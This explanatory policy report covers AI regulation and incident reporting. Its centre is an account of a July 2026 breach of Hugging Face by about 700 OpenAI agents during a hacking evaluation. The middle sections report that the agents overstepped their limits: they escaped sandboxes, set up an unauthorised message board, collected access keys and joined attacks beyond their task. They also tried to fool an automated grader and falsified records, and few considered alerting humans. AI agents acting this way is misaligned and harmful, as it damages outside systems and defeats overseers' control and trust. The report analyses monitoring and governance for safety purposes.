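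What counts as foreseeable also changes with knowledge. Hardly anyone would have predicted emergent misalignment before February 2025, but a provider could no longer plausibly call it unforeseeable. Research and incident reports therefore bring more risks under the definition without an amendment. They come too late to help the first people harmed by a new danger, and a duty to assess risks in advance cannot guarantee that anyone will think of that danger.

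### When companies adapt to the categories

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues more broadly against regulating AI by risk category. He says such rules treat risk as a fixed property of a system, when it depends on how people, companies and institutions use the system and respond to the rules. Companies may split a high-risk system into parts, relabel it or pass the risk to their customers. Officials then see more compliance, while the harm continues where they do not monitor it.

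New York's hiring law shows that the worry is realistic, because an employer there can avoid an audit by giving an interview slightly more weight than the software's score. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, would not allow this. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that human involvement would not change a system's classification. The guidelines would also treat several AI systems as one if together they materially influence a decision about a person, including when the systems are agents coordinating their actions.

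These guidelines are still a draft, and they address only part of the criticism. A company can also avoid a category by changing what it does. If companies were doing this to stay under the compute threshold, there should be unusually many models just below 10²⁵, much as reported incomes can cluster just below a tax threshold. Leading developers have strong commercial reasons to exceed the compute threshold, so any clustering would more likely appear among smaller companies.

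Paz proposes that regulators map how companies, users and institutions influence one another, simulate the effects of a rule before adopting it and revise it as they learn. The German fuel rule would have been a good one to simulate. But he gives no measured example of harm displaced by the AI Act, and his claim that no refinement of risk categories can make them effective is too strong. A ban on emotion recognition at work may still protect many workers even if it leads some employers to adopt other kinds of surveillance. A company also cannot use maps and simulations to work out which documents it must have ready next month. Regulators would find them most useful for deciding where to draw the lines between risk categories.

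### One system and one event

The Act's incident reporting has a similar weakness. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident after establishing a causal link to their system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and sets deadlines for doing so (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). The code sets parallel deadlines for providers of systemic-risk models and adds one for security breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

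| Event | High-risk systems | Systemic-risk models, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025, nearly two months after its deadline. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objects that the draft assumes that one system causes one event. The paper cites the German fuel market and the 2010 flash crash as cases in which programs interacted. It also describes a cyberattack that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The attackers divided the work into tasks that looked harmless, so Claude carried them out without learning their purpose, and no single task would clearly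 have been reportable.

Rewording the guidance would help with some of these cases. For example, two companies' systems might together cause a blackout even though each worked as designed. The definition of a serious incident covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", so the guidance could state that both companies must report. Each company may not have the other's records, so the guidance should also let them report a suspected interaction before either can prove it.

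The fuel case is further outside the Act's scope. Retail pricing is not one of the Act's high-risk uses, and a few extra cents a litre is not a serious incident under the Act. Even perfect guidance on interactions would not require a petrol station to report its margins. Lawmakers would have to extend the Act or leave such harm to competition authorities, who already have the price data.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also asked that outsiders and whistleblowers have ways to report problems. In August 2026 the AI Office opened confidential channels for complaints, for reports from people who work with AI providers, and for reports from companies that build on general-purpose models. These channels could bring in evidence of interactions that no single provider recognises, though the complaints channel covers only alleged breaches by providers the AI Office supervises.

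A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the draft guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Commission published a separate reporting form for them in November 2025, but the scope of the duty to report is still unclear. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), the consultant Bas Hennis argues that OpenAI may have reported an incident when the Act did not require it to. Over-reporting takes up some of officials' time, but it is safer than under-reporting while they have few cases to learn from. The Article 73 duty applies to high-risk systems, so the omnibus has probably delayed most reports under that article until December 2027.

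### Rules that companies can plan around

Companies have good reason to object to constant revision. A hospital buying a diagnostic system or a bank replacing its credit software may need a year or more to choose a supplier, test the product and train staff. If the requirements change halfway through, cautious buyers may wait, and small suppliers may run out of money. A Commission official gave legal certainty as a reason for delaying the high-risk guidelines, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. But the delay prolonged companies' uncertainty, and those that had prepared for August 2026 gained little from doing so.

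Rules can change and still be predictable if lawmakers announce in advance what will cause a change and how much notice companies will get. For instance, the Commission could commit to reviewing the compute threshold whenever a model trained with less compute than the threshold matches the scores, on an agreed set of tests, of a model trained with at least three times the threshold. Llama 3.3 might have prompted such a review in December 2024. If any new threshold applied only to training runs that began at least six months later, a developer could plan its next model without guessing what the Commission would do.

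## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026: agents acting together

The EU's incident rules are built around one AI system and one event. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI took part in a single break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out a week later. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covers events from the spring to late July, while *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrates on the week of the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group.

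### From a blocked task to a break-in

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and from other agents. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

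The test included 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, and some are probably impossible. An agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal software service that all the agents used. Other agents found the messages and replied. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks mentioned in the messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as a solved one.

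Much of the traffic was about ways to cheat. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated grader to check how they had reached their answers, and they looked for information about it so that they could fool it. OpenAI was not using that kind of grader. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which they treated as a possible source of that information. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle its datasets, collected access keys and copied four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to having administrator-level access across several clusters of computers.

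The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labelled about 60% as mainly seeking information about the grader, and roughly 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not check these labels closely. If the labels are right, the attack's main purpose was to learn how to deceive the automated grader, which is more worrying than a search for answers. Both reports found little sign that the agents were trying to deceive people.

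### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene before the break-in.

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving notes for one another | None reported |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission | An internal team notices the notes and the access at about this time |
| 27 June | A security tool reports suspicious scanning inside the research network | Staff trace it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
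| 4–5 July | The shared service fails under the agents' traffic | Staff discover that agents had taken control of it, rebuild it and resume testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | Staff stop the test and connect it with the breach |
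| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

The June alert had an innocent explanation, since a hacking test produces traffic that looks like hacking. But the staff who investigated it found that agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call team still advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later, after the outage, the leaders responsible for incidents did not recognise that the agents' messages mattered, although other people in the company had known about them since May. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

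The delay also affected the research model, which OpenAI trained during the weeks when agents could reach one another and the internet. Some training tasks rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Rebuilding the service on 6 July erased the old messages and removed the channel agents had used to leave them. But training had reinforced the behaviour, and within about two days new agents had found another way to leave messages.

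Under OpenAI's new default, staff should pause an activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. This shifts the burden of proof much as the precautionary principle does. How much it slows work depends on how often the monitor raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one agent in 1,000, a batch of 30,000 would produce 30 false alarms. Checking them could take 15 hours at half an hour each. OpenAI's report does not include a false-alarm rate.

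Hugging Face stopped the last intruders six days before OpenAI's own alert. By then the attack had already faded, because many agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended them but do not know what it was. The breach might have gone much further without this coincidence, so the damage it caused is a poor measure of how dangerous it was.

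### What only a group could do

A single agent could have tried to cheat or escape, but hundreds of them could divide the work. One agent that was running out of computing budget passed its notes to another with far more, which then sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job, calling a halt and vetoing a plan, but these did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

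Some agents endangered or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Many of them had already concluded that they would fail their own task, so they had little to lose. An evaluator who tests one agent alone cannot observe this behavior, because there are no other agents to help.

The presence of others also made it easier to continue. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack joined in. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task. One gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reason for continuing. Across about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so. The agents could also restrain each other, though they rarely did. When one asked for consent to email a dataset's owner, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first dropped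 the idea.

The message board fits the definition of emergence because nobody designed it into any single agent. Testing agents separately would probably miss this behavior. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a channel. An evaluator who runs 1,000 agents separately has a 90% chance of never seeing one do so. In a batch of 20,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one agent starts a channel, and the others only need to find it.

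Once they had found it, the agents' individual reluctance made little difference. If 80% of the 533 agents had joined instead of 90%, the number of attackers would have fallen only from 480 to about 426. Keeping the agents apart would have limited the attack far more than making each one more reluctant to join.

Evaluators can easily test part of this group behaviour by giving a single agent a message board filled with invented messages from other agents. If nine agents in ten would join an attack in that situation, three trials have a one in 1,000 chance of missing the problem. But somebody has to think of the test first, and it would not show what hundreds of agents can achieve by pooling their discoveries. To learn that, evaluators have to run the whole group, which requires a much better sandbox than the one OpenAI had.

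### The case for an ordinary security failure

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (2026) that the breach was a foreseeable failure of governance, because OpenAI chose to build such a model, chose the test and switched off safeguards. Thubron reports in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* that some sceptics blame sloppy engineering or suspect a publicity stunt. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it, which is hard to reconcile with a publicity stunt.

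The engineering criticism has more support. OpenAI gave many agents the same login details for one shared service. It set them a test whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited in the intended way, and gave some agents enough computing budget to keep trying for days. The shared service was a safety measure that let agents obtain software without contacting the internet, so Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new accidents applies closely.

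Branch overstates one point. To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI turned off the filters that stop them from doing so, but it left the sandbox in place. The agents escaped partly through flaws that the software's maker did not know about and that a competent engineer could also have missed. Designers should still assume that any one barrier may fail.

Incidents at other companies also suggest that a sandbox can fail without a thousand cooperating agents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. The models had been told that they were in a simulation and discounted evidence that they weren't. This is the reverse of the evaluation awareness that complicates other tests. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.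 Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Another OpenAI case involved a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

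Agents can therefore get out without acting as a group, though group behaviour helps explain how fast this attack grew and why so few agents held back. However, Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI they used to read the transcripts may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

### Safeguards that were switched off

After the breach, OpenAI estimated what difference the safeguards in its commercial products would have made. The instructions and software around its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task to less than 1% of its level in a comparable test without them. A second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested it on. The company also says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than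 a day before the break-in.

All these figures are reconstructions. OpenAI calls the first two results preliminary and gives no sample sizes. It also chose the tests after learning what had gone wrong, so the results are better evidence about this incident than about future ones.

A hundredfold reduction would still be valuable. In the earlier example, the chance of at least one of 20,000 agents starting a channel would fall from 86% to 2%. But an agent that would never start a channel might join one where hundreds of others are already working. OpenAI does not say in its report whether its test included messages from other agents.

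Some of these safeguards are also unsuitable for this kind of test, since a filter that blocks hacking would prevent the test from measuring it. Monitoring the agents' reasoning does not have that drawback, and OpenAI, which had concentrated it on its employees' coding agents, has now extended it to training and tests. This monitoring depends on models continuing to write down what they are doing, and the UK AI Security Institute has found that many of the conditions for this are weakening. Monitoring also helps only if somebody acts on the alerts, and on 27 June the staff had an alert and let the test continue.

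### Rules for a model that nobody outside can use

Most AI rules take effect when a company offers a product to others, but the model behind most of this attack had no outside users. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is unusual because it also covers internal use. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. This framework must cover risks from using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. These developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

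The duty to report an incident is much narrower. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies have 15 days to report one, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines this as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody has reported harm on that scale from the Hugging Face breach.

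One other provision might apply. It requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Some agents did falsify parts of their own records, though in the cases investigators found, they did so in small trials aimed at fooling the grader. The test was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach to California at all.

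The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework. This provision may be more useful here than the reporting duty because it could apply to a test that injured nobody. However, the company still decides how strict its framework is.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026 it asked California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. Such a requirement would address the gap the breach exposed. It could also favour OpenAI, as an executive quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez doubts that smaller competitors could absorb the cost as easily.

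New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, from 2028, requires annual independent audits of large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit could reveal that agents share login details or that nobody has authority to stop a test, but it would not catch a three-day attack in progress.

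The event that triggers the deadline matters more than the deadline's length. The table applies three deadlines to this case, including a seven-day deadline from a bill in Congress.

| Clock starts with | 72 hours | 7 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | 30 June | 4 July | 12 July |
| Discovery on 5 July that agents had controlled the service | 8 July | 12 July | 20 July |
| Link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 23 July | 27 July | 4 August |

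OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July, before any of the deadlines in the last row. To give officials a chance to prevent it, a law would have had to require the company to report the events of June or early July, before the agents had harmed anyone outside the company. A deadline of 15 days from the first alert would still have been too late, because the break-in began on 11 July.

### An investigation by invitation

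The investigators from METR and Redwood worked under limits set by OpenAI. They spent six days in its offices over three visits, and The Indian Express reports that they could study the agents' logs only there. OpenAI restricted the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from the last week. This period excluded the training in which the behaviour developed and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told the newspaper that the attack on OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

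OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, and OpenAI invited them back when the first data proved inadequate. They had much more access than outsiders usually get. Cotra said the team's view of the incident changed in big ways over the six days, which suggests that another day might have changed it again.

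The volume of data was another difficulty. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words and word fragments long, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to analyse them. Their main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found that it often accepted the agents' own view of events, and could not rule out that it had misled them. They could not question the research model at all. Even with more time, a public investigator would face the same problem and would need analysis software from a company not under investigation.

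OpenAI's report also omits the instructions its staff gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues only summarize the instructions, which they say clearly restricted each agent to one intended flaw in its target and warned that other methods would fail. This is evidence against the idea that the agents simply did as they were told.

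Some officials could demand more. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena two days before the reports came out, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Police and prosecutors can gather evidence of a crime, and the EU's AI Office can also request documents. But Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argue that no American agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their proposal for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The new body could order companies to preserve records, hand over documents and testify. It could open a case only when clear triggers were met, and the law would protect some confidential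 information.

### The bills before Congress

Two bills would create such a body. Senator Edward Markey's bill, introduced in September, proposes an independent five-member board that could issue subpoenas and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The board would also collect voluntary, anonymised reports of near misses. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in the House on 18 November, would put a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. This board could not regulate companies or assign liability, and would need a majority vote to open an investigation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Both bills focus on major cyber incidents, so a contained failure inside an AI company might not qualify for a full investigation.

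The AI Kill Switch Act was a direct response to the breach but might not have covered it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies to systems offered to third parties and to incidents outside structured testing. This attack began in a structured test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The American AI Security Act has a similar limit because, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require a government review before a model's release.

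Two reporting bills would come closer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity, including attempts to evade human oversight (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*). OpenAI's discovery on 5 July might have met that description. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report critical incidents, as well as catastrophic risks from internal use (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). As introduced, it would also replace the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

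None of these bills had become law by the start of December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kill Switch Act was still in committee and that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. More than two dozen House members have formed a caucus that plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents quickly, but a caucus has no subpoena power of its own.

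### What aviation learned from near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no national system passed the warning to other airlines.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to close that gap. NASA runs it, so pilots and controllers do not report their mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator that can punish them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally does not penalize a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days, though this protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received more than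 two million reports.

The NTSB, by contrast, investigates accidents whether or not the airline agrees. It cannot write safety rules, but it publishes its findings and recommends changes to those who can. Its probable-cause findings cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits over an accident, which helps keep finding the cause separate from assigning blame. OpenAI's outside investigation was open in some of the same ways, but OpenAI decided which questions to include.

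According to the FAA, the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Investigations and confidential reports helped regulators and airlines find the faults that most needed fixing, but better aircraft, training and collision warnings also contributed to the improvement.

A plane crash is hard to hide, but outsiders may never learn of a failed test inside an AI company. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore depend on a duty to report serious failures. Reporters' identities are also harder to protect than in aviation, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Many people in the field could identify the source of a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, even if it gave no name. Legal limits on using such reports for punishment would protect the reporter better than anonymity alone.

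Collecting reports also achieves little if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found in existing records 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport. The FAA had the data but had not closed the helicopter route.
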